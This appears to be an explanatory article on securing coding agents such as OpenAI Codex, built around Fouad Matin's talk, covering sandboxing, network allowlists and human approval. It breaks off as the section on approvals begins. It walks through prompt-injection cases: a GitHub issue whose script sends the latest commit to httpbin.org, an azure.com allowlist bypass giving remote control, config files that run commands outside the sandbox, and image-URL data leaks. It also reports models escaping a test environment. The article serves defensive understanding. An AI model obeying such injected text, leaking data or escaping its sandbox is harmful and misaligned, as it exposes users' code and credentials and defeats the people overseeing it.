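# Fouad Matin on securing coding agents such as OpenAI Codex

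## Who Fouad Matin is, and why running code makes an agent risky

Fouad Matin is a security engineer at OpenAI who has worked on Codex, the company's family of coding agents, and on Codex CLI, the open-source version that runs in a terminal. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by reading files, running commands and editing code in a loop. Because it acts on a real computer, it can do damage that a chatbot's wrong answer cannot, either by mistake or because an outsider has managed to steer it. Matin publicly argues for limits that engineers should put on these agents.

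Before joining OpenAI, Matin was co-founder and chief executive of Indent, which sold access-control software to companies. Matin and Gillespie, in *Indent raises $5.6m for on-demand access control*, explained that an engineer who needed to see production server logs requested permission through an app, a reviewer approved the request in Slack, a chat program, and the permission expired automatically when its time ran out. According to Zhao (2024), in *OpenAI quietly recruited the security team invested by Altman*, Indent was founded in 2018 and Matin announced the move to OpenAI on 23 May 2024. Matin started on OpenAI's security team and then moved to a new team, Agent Robustness and Control. That team is part of post-training, the stage at which a lab shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Matin's most recent job title is OpenAI's Cyber Team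 Lead, listed for 2026 in AI Engineer's conference profile *Fouad Matin*.

There is fairly little material on what Matin thinks about agents. AI Engineer counts one conference talk by him. The other sources are his code contributions to Codex, a December 2025 interview with the news outlet Axios, some short public updates, and older material about Indent.

The main source is Matin's talk *Safety and security for code-executing agents* (2025), given at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for people who build software with language models. Matin said that OpenAI had launched internet access for Codex "yesterday", or maybe two days before. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) gives the launch date as 3 June, so the talk took place on 4 or 5 June 2025. It lasts less than fourteen minutes, and many of its claims are a practitioner's assertions, without supporting figures.

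### What a coding agent does

Bolin (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, described the process step by step in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The agent program, or harness, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the request is for a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls.

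The model only produces text. The harness turns that text into actions on a machine, so the harness or the operating system beneath it can also block them. Whatever the agent reads ends up in the prompt. In Bolin's example, the user wants to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. When the model requests the file, its contents go into the same prompt as the user's instructions. OpenAI's models give more weight to some parts of a prompt than to others, and the most to OpenAI's own system message. But this weighting is a tendency learned in training, and doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore a sentence in a README.

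Codex comes in two main forms, which run commands in different places. Codex cloud, which Matin calls "Codex in ChatGPT", launched on 16 May 2025. For each task, OpenAI's servers start a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves like a small computer, and load a copy of the user's code into it. The agent edits and tests the copy, which OpenAI estimates typically takes 1 to 30 minutes. The user can then read the result and turn it into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before merging it into the main code. At launch, the container had no internet access while the agent worked.

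Codex CLI had come out a month earlier. On the day of its release, Willison (2025) noted in *openai/codex* that it was open source, unlike Anthropic's similar tool, Claude Code. Codex CLI runs on the user's own computer, so its commands act on the user's real files, next to any passwords, keys and unrelated projects stored there. If nothing else stops it, a destructive command ruins the original files, whereas in Codex cloud it would ruin a copy. OpenAI has since added a desktop app and an extension for code editors, which its *Running Codex safely* groups with the CLI as local versions of Codex.

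### Why every agent might end up running code

Early in the talk, Matin predicted that "every agent will become a code-executing agent". Every leading lab, Matin said, is raising its scores on coding benchmarks and trying to make coding agents usable in practice, so the models are becoming very good at writing and running code. Matin also said that running a few lines of code is often the most efficient way to reach a goal, even one that has nothing to do with software. Matin admitted to having thought, on joining OpenAI, that code was only a tool for software engineering. If both claims are right, a model that is good at code and has somewhere to run it will use code for all sorts of jobs.

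Matin's example came from the April 2025 release of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its predecessor, o1, reasoned from an image as the user supplied it. o3 could also run code to crop the image to the relevant part or extract the text with character-recognition software, even though the prompt didn't tell it to run anything. OpenAI's announcement of the feature, *Thinking with images*, includes a similar case. A user uploads a photograph and asks what is written on a notebook, and the model loads the file, finds the writing upside down, rotates the picture and crops it.

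Matin said of the model's choice of tool that "it just knew", which overstates it a little, because OpenAI had supplied the tools and trained o3 to transform images with them as part of its reasoning. The evidence is also better for accuracy than for efficiency. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reported large gains on tests of visual perception, including 95.7% accuracy on a visual search benchmark called V*, but it also warned that the models sometimes made redundant tool calls and image edits. And one company's models are weak evidence for a claim about "every agent". But the security argument doesn't need such strong claims. A user asked an ordinary question about a picture, and the model ran a program. If that happens often, companies will face the risks of code execution even if they never set out to buy a coding tool.

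A change in how engineers build agents has the same effect. In the older design that Matin described, one model classified the user's request, the software loaded a prompt and a set of tools for that type of task, several loops ran in a chain, something checked whether the work was finished, and another model wrote the reply. Matin thinks engineers generally no longer need this and can give a reasoning model its tools and let it decide when to write and run code. That is simpler, but the older design also limited what an agent could do, whether or not anyone intended it to. An agent whose only tool looks up customer orders can do nothing else, while one with a tool that runs arbitrary code can do anything that the user account it runs under can do.

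For years, the model's capability limited what an agent could do. Matin thinks o3 and its contemporaries had become capable and reliable enough that permission was the new constraint. The rest of his talk therefore addresses what an agent should be able to do and what guardrails it should have in its working environment.

### The comparison with remote code execution

Matin told the audience that when a model writes and runs code on its own, security engineers call it remote code execution, or RCE. The term normally describes a flaw that lets someone remotely run commands of their choosing on another person's computer. Engineers rank it among the worst flaws a program can have, because the intruder can do everything the program can and can often use that to gain further access.

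As a description of the mechanics, the comparison is close. Codex CLI in its usual set-up sends each prompt over the internet to OpenAI's servers, and the text that comes back determines which commands run on the user's laptop. The owner of the laptop did not write those commands and may not read them first. An engineer who discovered this behaviour in a web server would file an urgent bug report. (Codex cloud fits the phrase less literally, since the commands run in OpenAI's container and the user's own machine stays out of it.)

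A coding agent differs from an ordinary case of RCE because its owner grants the power to run code on purpose. In ordinary RCE, an attacker gains that power without anyone meaning to give it, and a patch removes it. Patching it out of a coding agent would remove most of the product too, so the remaining option is to limit how far the power reaches. That is an access-control problem, much like the ones Indent worked on.

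But the owner agreed to let the model run commands only for the owner's task. If a stranger plants text that steers the model, this becomes "remote code execution" in its full, alarming sense, because the stranger is using the access the owner granted to run commands the owner never agreed to.

### What can go wrong

Matin said prompt injection and data exfiltration were the most common failures OpenAI had observed and "probably number one in our priority queue". Prompt injection means that someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a code repository, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. It works because, in the loop Bolin described, the user's request and the stranger's text arrive in the same prompt. Exfiltration means sending private data, such as source code or passwords, to someone who should not have it.

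These are a cause and an effect, and either can occur alone. An injected instruction might tell the agent to delete files, which leaks nothing. An agent might also leak a password without an attacker, by copying it into a log that outsiders can read. But Matin has good reason to pair them, because a coding agent usually has access to private code, often reads text written by strangers, and may have a network connection that can send data out. When an agent has all three, an attacker only needs to get a few sentences in front of the model to cause a leak.

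Matin gave no counts to support the ranking, but it matches that of OWASP, a volunteer organisation that publishes lists of the main security risks in software. In a talk that IT Revolution hosts, a speaker from OWASP said that prompt injection had topped its list for language-model applications since the first edition. The agreement between two groups of specialists is some evidence for the ranking, though it reflects their priorities and doesn't show how many attacks succeed.

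An agent can also do harm by honest mistake, without anyone deceiving it. Matin's examples were an agent that unintentionally installs a malicious package and one that unintentionally writes vulnerable code. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a program depends on, and some people publish packages with hostile code inside. The attacker who publishes one never addresses the agent, which chooses badly while trying to do its job. Vulnerable code can be written without any attacker involved, and the damage may come months later, after someone has merged the code and deployed it on an important system. A defence that looks only for suspicious instructions will miss both mistakes, because neither involves any.

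Matin's list ended with privilege escalation and sandbox escape, which are failures of the boundary around the agent. Privilege escalation occurs when a program obtains rights that its owner did not give it, such as those of an administrator's account. A sandbox is a restricted environment, enforced by the operating system or a container, that limits what a program can read, write or contact. An escape occurs when the program reaches something outside it. An injected instruction or a mistake by the agent could cause either failure. They belong on the list in their own right because they defeat the protection against everything else on it. A sound container confines the damage a misbehaving agent can do, but one that lets the agent out leaves the user as exposed as having no container.

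### The appeal to OpenAI's own rules

After listing the failures, Matin turned to the Preparedness Framework, a policy that OpenAI first published in December 2023. It concerns "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", according to a job listing quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* (2025). Matin drew one requirement from it, that companies deploying agents at large scale have safeguards to avoid misalignment, in which a model acts against what its developers or users intend. He said that OpenAI holds itself to this requirement in building Codex, and that organisations that bring coding agents into their workplaces should consider it too.

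The framework fits Matin's list a little loosely, because it is about severe harm and most of the failures he lists are ordinary problems for a software company, such as a leaked repository or a bad dependency. Prompt injection is also an awkward example of misalignment, since the model is following instructions from the wrong person. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* names misuse separately, in the phrase "misuse and misalignment safeguards", and an injected instruction looks at least as much like misuse. The framework is also a company's policy for itself and doesn't bind the customers Matin was addressing, so for them his appeal to it amounts to advice from a supplier that says it follows the same advice.

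Matin's advice is the same however one classifies the failures. He recommended running the agent in a sandbox, disabling or limiting its internet access, and having a human review its operations or the final code. The sandbox was among the first safeguards OpenAI put in place, and Matin said it should give the model the right guardrails "even if it does attempt to do something wrong".

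## Sandboxing: limiting what the agent's code can touch

Matin said the best way to sandbox an agent is generally to give it "its own computer", as OpenAI did with Codex cloud. The agent works in a container with no access to the user's machine and produces a pull request at the end. Matin called this "practically as safe as you can get".

The container is safe mostly because it lacks the user's other projects, saved passwords and browser sessions. It holds a copy of one project and the tools needed to work on it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, each task runs in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install the packages the project depends on, and it has any secrets the user has configured, such as a password for a private package store. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts work, which it does offline by default.

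The agent's edits stay out of the real project until someone merges the pull request. But harmful code that gets through review can still run later on a machine with far more access than the container had.

Matin pointed out that a separate computer still needs all the dependencies and access that the task requires, and each piece of access gives an attacker something to target. Many developers also want an agent to work on the files on their own machine, with the tools they have already installed. Matin recommended that these developers use a local container, or a sandbox that the application or operating system provides.

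### How the local sandbox works

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny it. When the model requests a command, Codex CLI starts it under restrictions that the kernel enforces. These restrictions apply even if someone has tricked the model into requesting the command.

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, which Apple has included in the operating system since Leopard in 2007. A Seatbelt policy is a list of rules that allow or deny particular actions, such as reading a certain folder. A cautious policy denies everything except what the program needs. Matin said documentation for Seatbelt was hard to find, so the team used OpenAI's models to research existing examples. The team was "heavily inspired by Chromium", the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome. Browsers have a similar problem to coding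 agents because they constantly run website code that the user has never inspected. According to Chromium's developers, a process in their design confines itself with a policy that also covers any processes it starts, and by default it can access only listed resources.

Codex also borrowed some of the rules themselves from Chrome. *Fix MacOS multiprocessing by relaxing sandbox* (Hao, 2025) added a rule in August under the comment "Added on top of Chrome profile". Python programs that split their work across several processes had been failing because macOS counted one of their coordination signals as a disk write, even though it created no file. Hao asked ChatGPT whether loosening the policy was acceptable, concluded that it was, and asked reviewers to look closely. A coding agent runs whatever tools a project uses, and their needs are harder to predict than those of a browser's processes.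 OpenAI therefore has to keep adding exceptions to the borrowed policy, any of which could be a mistake.

Linux had no single equivalent that suited Codex in 2025, so OpenAI combined two kernel features. Willison (2025) explained in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Landlock controls which files and folders a process can use, while seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. Codex used seccomp to block the calls that programs need for network connections.

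Matin described the Linux sandbox as "unprivileged", which means a user can set it up without administrator rights. If Codex had to run as an administrator to build its sandbox, a bug in Codex could give those rights to the code it was supposed to contain. Matin also said the design was meant to prevent privilege escalation.

The restrictions have to cover any programs that the model's command starts, because one command usually starts others. A command to run a project's tests might start a test runner, which starts the project's own scripts, which start a shell. If the limits applied only to the first program, any script could get around them by launching another program. The kernel therefore passes the restrictions on to every child process. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples of tools that inherit them.

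### Changing files, reading files and sending data out

A sandbox can stop a program from changing files, reading them, or sending data elsewhere. A policy can provide one of these protections without the others.

In June 2025 Matin said that in Codex CLI's automatic mode, the agent could only "read and write files within the directory that it's run in", and could make network calls only through commands the user had approved in advance. Under that policy, a malicious script in one project could not read a password stored in another.

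OpenAI's later accounts are different. Wiesen wrote in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the default mode lets Codex read files "almost anywhere" but write only in the workspace, the folder where the user started it. The Linux version works the same way. According to *codex-linux-sandbox*, OpenAI's README for that part of the code, a command can read the whole disk but write only in chosen folders. OpenAI (2026) described the sandbox's boundary in terms of where Codex can write, whether it can reach the network and which paths stay protected, but didn't mention reading.

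OpenAI may have widened read access after the talk, or Matin may have simplified. Willison's summary, from five months later, mentions limits on writing and network access but none on reading. Either way, Matin's sentence is not a reliable description of the current product.

Broad read access is practical because compilers, language runtimes and shared libraries are scattered across the disk, and a program that could read only the project folder would often fail to start. But the same disk holds private keys, other clients' code and personal documents.

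Because the agent can read so many files, keeping them secret depends on limiting its network access. An injected instruction might get the agent to run a script that looks for a private key in the user's home folder. Under the default settings, the script may well find and read the key, but it can't send it anywhere. If the user has turned on unrestricted network access, perhaps just to install a package, the same script can send the key to a stranger, even though no file permission has changed.

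Even when commands have no network access, some data still leaves the machine, because command output, including any password the agent prints, goes to OpenAI's servers in the prompt. A script could also copy a key into a project file, which the user might later publish with the rest of the code.

OpenAI lets users narrow the read access by writing a permission profile that blocks the agent from reading particular files or patterns of file names, while leaving it free to edit the project. This is probably worth doing for anyone who keeps passwords on the machine they code on, though they have to know where the passwords are.

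OpenAI also makes a few folders inside the workspace read-only by default. The most important are `.git`, which holds the project's version history and can hold scripts that Git runs automatically, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. An agent that could edit those folders could add commands that another program would later run outside the sandbox.

### Changes since the talk

After the talk, Matin added a `codex sandbox` command for macOS and Linux, in a commit of 5 October 2025 preserved in *Agent IDE*, a fork of the Codex repository. It runs any command the user chooses under the Codex sandbox, so users can check what the sandbox blocks, for example whether a command can read their home folder, without involving a model. OpenAI now lists a Windows version too. Codex already had this function under the name `codex debug`, which Matin kept as an alias while updating the documentation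 to use the new name. The change made the test easier to find but didn't strengthen the sandbox itself. The commit message links to a Codex task, so Matin probably had Codex's help in writing it.

OpenAI made a bigger change on Linux in March 2026, when it replaced Landlock with bubblewrap as the default. Bubblewrap is a program that gives each command its own view of the system. According to *codex-linux-sandbox*, bubblewrap first presents the entire disk as read-only, then makes the chosen folders writable, and then makes protected folders such as `.git` read-only again. Landlock handles that last step poorly because its rules grant access to a folder and everything in it. Bubblewrap also hides the machine's other processes from the command and, when network access is off, gives the command a separate network environment with no route out. OpenAI kept seccomp as a second block on network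 calls and set a kernel flag that stops the command from gaining new privileges. Users can still switch back to Landlock.

The new design depends on a Linux feature that lets ordinary users create these separate environments, and some distributions restrict it because attackers have used it to reach bugs in the kernel. OpenAI's instructions include an administrator command that lifts the restriction, so users on those systems may have to loosen that protection to use the sandbox. Bubblewrap can also fail inside Docker, a common tool for running containers. In that case, OpenAI advises making the Docker container the boundary and turning off Codex's own sandbox. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

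Windows took longest. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox at all. Users had to approve nearly every command, even ones that only read a file, or give the agent full access. Wiesen considered three existing Windows tools and rejected all of them:

- AppContainer isolates an app strongly, but it suits apps that know in advance what they will need. A coding agent may use shells, Git, Python and any other program it decides on.
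- Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine, which is close to Matin's idea of a separate computer. But Codex had to work on the user's real files with the user's real tools, and the Home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity labels mark files and programs by how far Windows trusts them, and a low-trust program can't write to a higher-trust file. To use them, OpenAI would have had to mark the project folder as low-trust, and every other low-trust program on the machine could then have written to it.

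OpenAI's first prototype created an artificial identity for the sandbox and let commands write only where both the user and that identity had permission. It needed no administrator rights and controlled file changes well, but its network protection was much weaker. Codex changed settings so that common tools tried to connect through a dead address, but a program could ignore the settings and connect anyway. Wiesen called this protection "advisory" and judged it too risky because even non-malicious software might bypass it by accident.

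The redesigned version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. Creating the accounts and the rule requires administrator permission during setup, so OpenAI gave up the fully unprivileged design to get a network block that programs can't simply ignore.

By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, so the separate sandbox accounts came with something close to the read limit Matin had described. OpenAI deliberately removed that limit. Its setup program lets the accounts read the real user's profile, because OpenAI expects the sandbox to be able to read whatever the user can. On Windows, the firewall therefore has to stop the agent's code from sending out what it reads.

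### Flaws in the parts outside the sandbox

Isolation can fail outright. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) covers OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers also found two flaws in Codex itself that were more ordinary. In both, the vulnerable software ran before the agent's restrictions applied, so a perfect sandbox around the agent would not have helped.

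One was a command injection flaw, in which a program treats text from an outsider as part of a command. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* traced it to how Codex handled the names of branches, the parallel versions of a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that an attacker could use it to obtain GitHub access tokens, the temporary credentials that let Codex act on a user's repositories. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection*, the flaw was in the container's setup stage, and in some automated code reviews it exposed tokens with broader access than a single user's.

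BeyondTrust reported the problem to OpenAI in December 2025, and OpenAI had fixed all the reported issues by late January 2026, according to VPNCentral. TechRadar's *Not just development tools* lists the fixes as stricter input checks, safer handling of text in shell commands, and tighter controls on tokens. The public learned of the flaw on 30 March, when SiliconANGLE (2026) covered BeyondTrust's report.

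Despite this flaw, the container kept the attacker away from the user's laptop, so Matin's description of it as "fully isolated" is fair as far as the user's computer is concerned. But the description doesn't fit the user's GitHub account, which Codex has to be able to reach. To fetch the project, Codex had to bring a GitHub credential into the container's environment, and that credential could give access to private code stored elsewhere. The attacker didn't need to deceive the model to exploit the flaw.

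The other flaw concerns local versions of Codex. A project can include a configuration file that lists outside tools for Codex to connect to and the commands that start them. PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files* showed that once a user marks a folder as trusted, Codex runs those commands immediately and outside the sandbox. A hostile file could therefore expose anything the user's account can reach, and PromptArmor demonstrated this by stealing a dummy credentials file. The folder stays trusted when its files change, so Codex also runs commands from a configuration file that arrives in a later update.

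PromptArmor reported this on 14 February 2026. Two days later it received the reply that the user was "already accepting the risk" and that Codex was working as intended. OpenAI has a point, since Codex asks whether the user trusts the folder, and OpenAI documents that trusting a folder loads its project settings. But the on-screen question warned only about prompt injection. A user could reasonably say yes, expecting the sandbox to contain any trouble, without knowing that saying yes would start programs outside it. PromptArmor recommends that organisations use Codex's administrator settings to allow only approved tools and start-up commands. A developer without an administrator has to read the project's configuration file before opening the folder in Codex, and check it again after each update.

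## Internet access and prompt injection

Matin's second recommendation was to turn off or limit the agent's internet access, which Matin called probably the most likely route for both prompt injection and exfiltration. An agent that looks up documentation or reads a GitHub comment brings a stranger's words into its prompt, and the same connection can then carry the user's code out. A hostile file already in the repository can also mislead the agent, but the agent can't send anything out without a connection. Matin gave no figures, so the ranking rests mostly on this reasoning.

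### What an attacker needs

A theft of this kind needs hostile text, private data and a way out, and it fails if any of them is missing.

Hostile text is the hardest threat to keep out. OpenAI said in its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), a document on Codex's safety tests, that with the network off, injections could come only from the connected repository, its dependencies and the environment the user had set up. Those sources still contain a lot of text, since a typical project depends on packages by many people the user has never met.

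Private data is also hard to remove, because the agent needs the project's code to do its job. Codex cloud's container limits what an attacker can steal to little more than that code, which may not be worth stealing if the project is open source but may be valuable if it belongs to a company.

The attacker's means of sending data out is the easiest to remove, because an agent rarely needs to send anything to edit files or run tests. Blocking network access removes it for the agent's commands, while an allowlist limits those commands to named domains. Training only makes the model less likely to obey the hostile text, without removing anything the attacker needs.

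OpenAI also listed a backdoor in the user's code among the possible harms of a prompt injection. Blocking network access won't stop that, because the backdoor reaches the real project through the pull request.

### A GitHub issue with instructions in it

In Matin's example, a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue and pastes in the link. An issue is a page where people report a bug or ask for a change, and almost anyone can write one on a public project. This issue contains an instruction for the agent to post the latest commit, the most recent set of saved changes, to an outside address.

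OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of prompt injection that looks like an ordinary bug report. The report describes a script error and includes a request to run the script and provide the output. The script is a single line that prints the latest commit and sends it to httpbin.org, a public site for testing web requests that stands in for the attacker's server. OpenAI says this leaks the last commit message, but the command normally prints the changed code as well, so the attack could also expose a company's unreleased work.

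Developers often run scripts from bug reports, so a request to run one isn't obviously hostile. Matin said that Codex "tries to do exactly what you ask" and would run the script. The outcome then depends on the network settings.

With unrestricted access, only the model's judgement protects the user. If the model runs the script, a single request leaks the commit. The user loses no convenience, since every link and download works.

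With the internet off, the agent can't open the link, so it never reads the attacker's text. If the user pastes the issue into the prompt instead, the model may still run the script, but the script's request fails. The user has to supply any documentation by hand, and any package they forgot to install during setup stays missing.

If an allowlist includes github.com but not httpbin.org, the agent can read the issue and the model may well follow the hostile text in it, but the connection to httpbin.org fails. Links and package downloads still work if the user allows the domains the project needs. OpenAI warns that identifying those domains can take some trial and error.

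Codex cloud also lets the user restrict the agent's web requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are methods meant for fetching information. The script in the example uses POST, which submits data, so it would fail even if httpbin.org were on the allowlist. But a GET request can also carry data in the address it requests, and an attacker could rewrite the script to use one. The method limit is therefore much more useful with a tight allowlist than alone. It also stops the agent from using services that require it to submit something, such as a tool for filing tickets.

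### Why Matin puts the system above the model

Matin described two kinds of defence against the GitHub issue. Model-level controls include training the model to recognise such instructions and flagging content that looks suspicious. System-level controls are limits that software outside the model enforces. He wanted both, but called the system-level control the most "deterministic and authoritative", and said the agent shouldn't even be able to call httpbin in this case.

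"Deterministic" here means the same request gets the same answer every time, whatever is in the prompt. "Authoritative" means the model can't overrule the answer. A model's refusal is neither, because it depends partly on how the attacker words the request, and the attacker can keep rewording it.

Following instructions closely makes Codex useful, but training it to resist prompt injection also has to work against that trait. A hostile instruction may look just like one the user could have written, so the model has to work out whose instruction it is as well as what it is. This is hard when the user has asked the agent to act on a stranger's bug report.

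A network rule applies regardless of intent, so it also covers mistakes. OpenAI noted that an agent with network access could accidentally flood a website with requests or destroy data in a remote database.

The training is still useful even though the rule is authoritative, because users don't always keep the network off. Once they allow some sites, the model's judgement is the main protection against misuse of those sites. It also matters for harms that don't need a connection, such as backdoors. Matin also said that using a second language model to monitor the agent was valuable but "not quite there yet" compared with the certainty of a deterministic control.

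### How well models resist injections

OpenAI tested codex-1, the model behind Codex at launch, on a set of prompt injections written for the Codex environment. Some were meant to make the model abandon its coding task, and others to make it do something specific later, such as give "HACKED!" as its final answer. The model ignored the attacks 98% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (September 2025) reports the same score for GPT-5-Codex, and its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) reports 100% for that model.

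These scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't say how many attacks the test contained or whether the attacker could adapt after a failure, and neither published example involves stealing data. A perfect score may only mean that the test had become too easy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published a month later, omits the test from its section on model-specific risks, as does OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

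A stronger attacker, OpenAI's GPT-Red, did much better against a related model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models by rewarding it for finding prompts that made them break higher-priority instructions. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a different model and was tested on different scenarios. Even so, the 100% does not measure how the Codex model would do against a determined attacker.

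OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train later models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which matter most for a coding agent, succeeded 3.77% of the time, or about 75 times as often. In these attacks, the instructions arrive through a tool or in outside content, as they do in Matin's GitHub issue.

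OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with the model. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, which tests AI systems by attacking them, on 1,810 attacks covering coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

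Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can plant the same text in many places with little effort. If a model resists 98% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). At 99.79% resistance, the attacker needs about 480 attempts for the same chance. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that the improvement is large and that repeated attacks can still succeed.

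Progress hasn't been steady either. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on resisting known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside apps, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. A company relying only on the model's resistance could have become less safe by upgrading.

These percentages are not the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic pointed out. That probability also depends on how often an agent encounters hostile text and what it can access when it does. Willison (2026) thought the labs' training appeared to make injections much harder, but still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. Some 6,000 injection attempts against an agent that read email had failed, but Willison said even this "provides no guarantees".

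### How the defaults changed

Codex cloud kept its strict offline rule for less than three weeks, until 3 June 2025, when OpenAI let users turn on internet access during tasks. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quoted chief executive Sam Altman's announcement that access was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs". OpenAI later explained that users had said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. The agent might, for example, need a package that the user had forgotten to install.

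Internet access in Codex cloud is still off by default. Users who turn it on for an environment can start with an empty allowlist, choose a preset list called "Common dependencies", or allow every domain. They can add the method limit to any of these.

Local versions of Codex also block network access for commands by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on network access for local commands gives them unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate network proxy that checks connections against a list of domains. The proxy is off by default, and once on, it allows no outside destinations until the user adds some. Someone in a hurry to install a package could easily change the first setting without learning about the second.

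Web search has its own setting. By default, local Codex searches a cached index of web results that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to show the agent a new page, but a hostile page could already be in the index, and OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Unlike the original Codex cloud agent, a local agent can therefore read text from the web even when its commands have no network access.

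OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. It wrote in May 2026 that it doesn't run Codex with open-ended outbound access. Its sample configuration allows a Microsoft login domain and OpenAI's own subdomains, a much shorter list than the preset it offers cloud customers. The configuration also blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com and limits web search to the cache. Unfamiliar domains need approval.

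### Where a fixed rule fails

The "Common dependencies" preset contains 71 domains that developers often need for downloading packages and building software. On the day it launched, Willison warned that any of them might provide a way to leak data. Someone reported one a week later. In *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, published by Embrace The Red in August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that the entry for azure.com was too broad. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can rent a server with a name that ends in azure.com, so an attacker could run a server that the allowlist accepted. Combined with a prompt injection, this gave Rehberger remote control of the Codex container, including its code and settings.

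Rehberger reported the problem on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI closed the report the same day as "Not Applicable". The network rule had worked as configured, and OpenAI warned users about internet access. But OpenAI wrote the preset, and a user who picks a list called "Common dependencies" would reasonably expect it to exclude servers that strangers can rent. OpenAI's documentation still lists azure.com among the 71 domains. Rehberger advises skipping the preset and listing only the exact domains a project needs.

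Even checking for an exact domain name isn't foolproof. A program connects to a numerical address that it looks up from the name, and whoever controls the name can change that address. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the name points somewhere harmless during the check and to a private machine on the user's network when the program connects. OpenAI says the local proxy's checks reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, and recommends that anyone who expects such attacks add a lower-level control, such as a firewall.

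A network rule also covers only the traffic that passes through it, which in local Codex means traffic from the agent's commands. The desktop app is a separate program with its own connection, and on macOS it used to load remote images automatically when they appeared in the model's replies. According to *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), which OpenAI filed in July 2026 in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws, an injected instruction could make the model write an image address containing private data. The app would then request the image, sending the data to the attacker's server without a click from the user. This put source code, passwords for online services and data from connected tools at risk.

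The flaw has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, and the CVE Program lists no known attacks using it. Version 26.527.31326 of the app fixes it by no longer loading remote images. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes the same kind of flaw, which PromptArmor reported in April 2026 and OpenAI has also fixed. When a user asked Codex to review their email, a hostile message caused the contents of other emails to leak. Turning off the network for the agent's commands would not have prevented the leak, because the app made the request.

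Codex cloud restricts network access only after setup, so a malicious package that runs code during installation could send out the user's configured secrets.

Matin's word "deterministic" accurately describes what happens to a request once it reaches the rule. If httpbin.org isn't on the allowlist, every attempt to contact it fails, however persuasive the injected text is. But people still have to choose a sensible list and make sure that every program on the machine has to obey it, and in 2025 and 2026 they sometimes failed to.

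Such mistakes are easier to fix than a model's tendency to obey the wrong person. Now that the desktop app doesn't load remote images, an injection can't leak data through them, however it is worded. Removing azure.com from the preset would block Rehberger's route just as completely, though projects that download from Azure would stop working until their owners added the exact domains they need.

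## Approvals, human review and how much autonomy to allow

A sandbox or a network rule can block an action, but neither can judge whether a permitted action is a good idea. The third safeguard is therefore human review, which Matin called one of the strongest mitigations available. The hard part is deciding how often the agent should ask for approval. Matin wanted to avoid both "YOLO mode", in which the agent never stops for permission, and making someone approve every `ls`, a command that only lists the files in a folder.

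Matin's solution was to let the agent act freely inside a tight boundary and bring in a person when an action would cross it. In Codex CLI's automatic mode, the agent could run `pytest` or `npm test`, two common commands for testing a project, as often as it needed without approval, because the sandbox limited the damage a bad run could do. Matin said that an agent with its network fully disabled can be left to work for as long as possible, but that letting it go online to read documentation or install packages takes more thought.

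### The cost of asking too often

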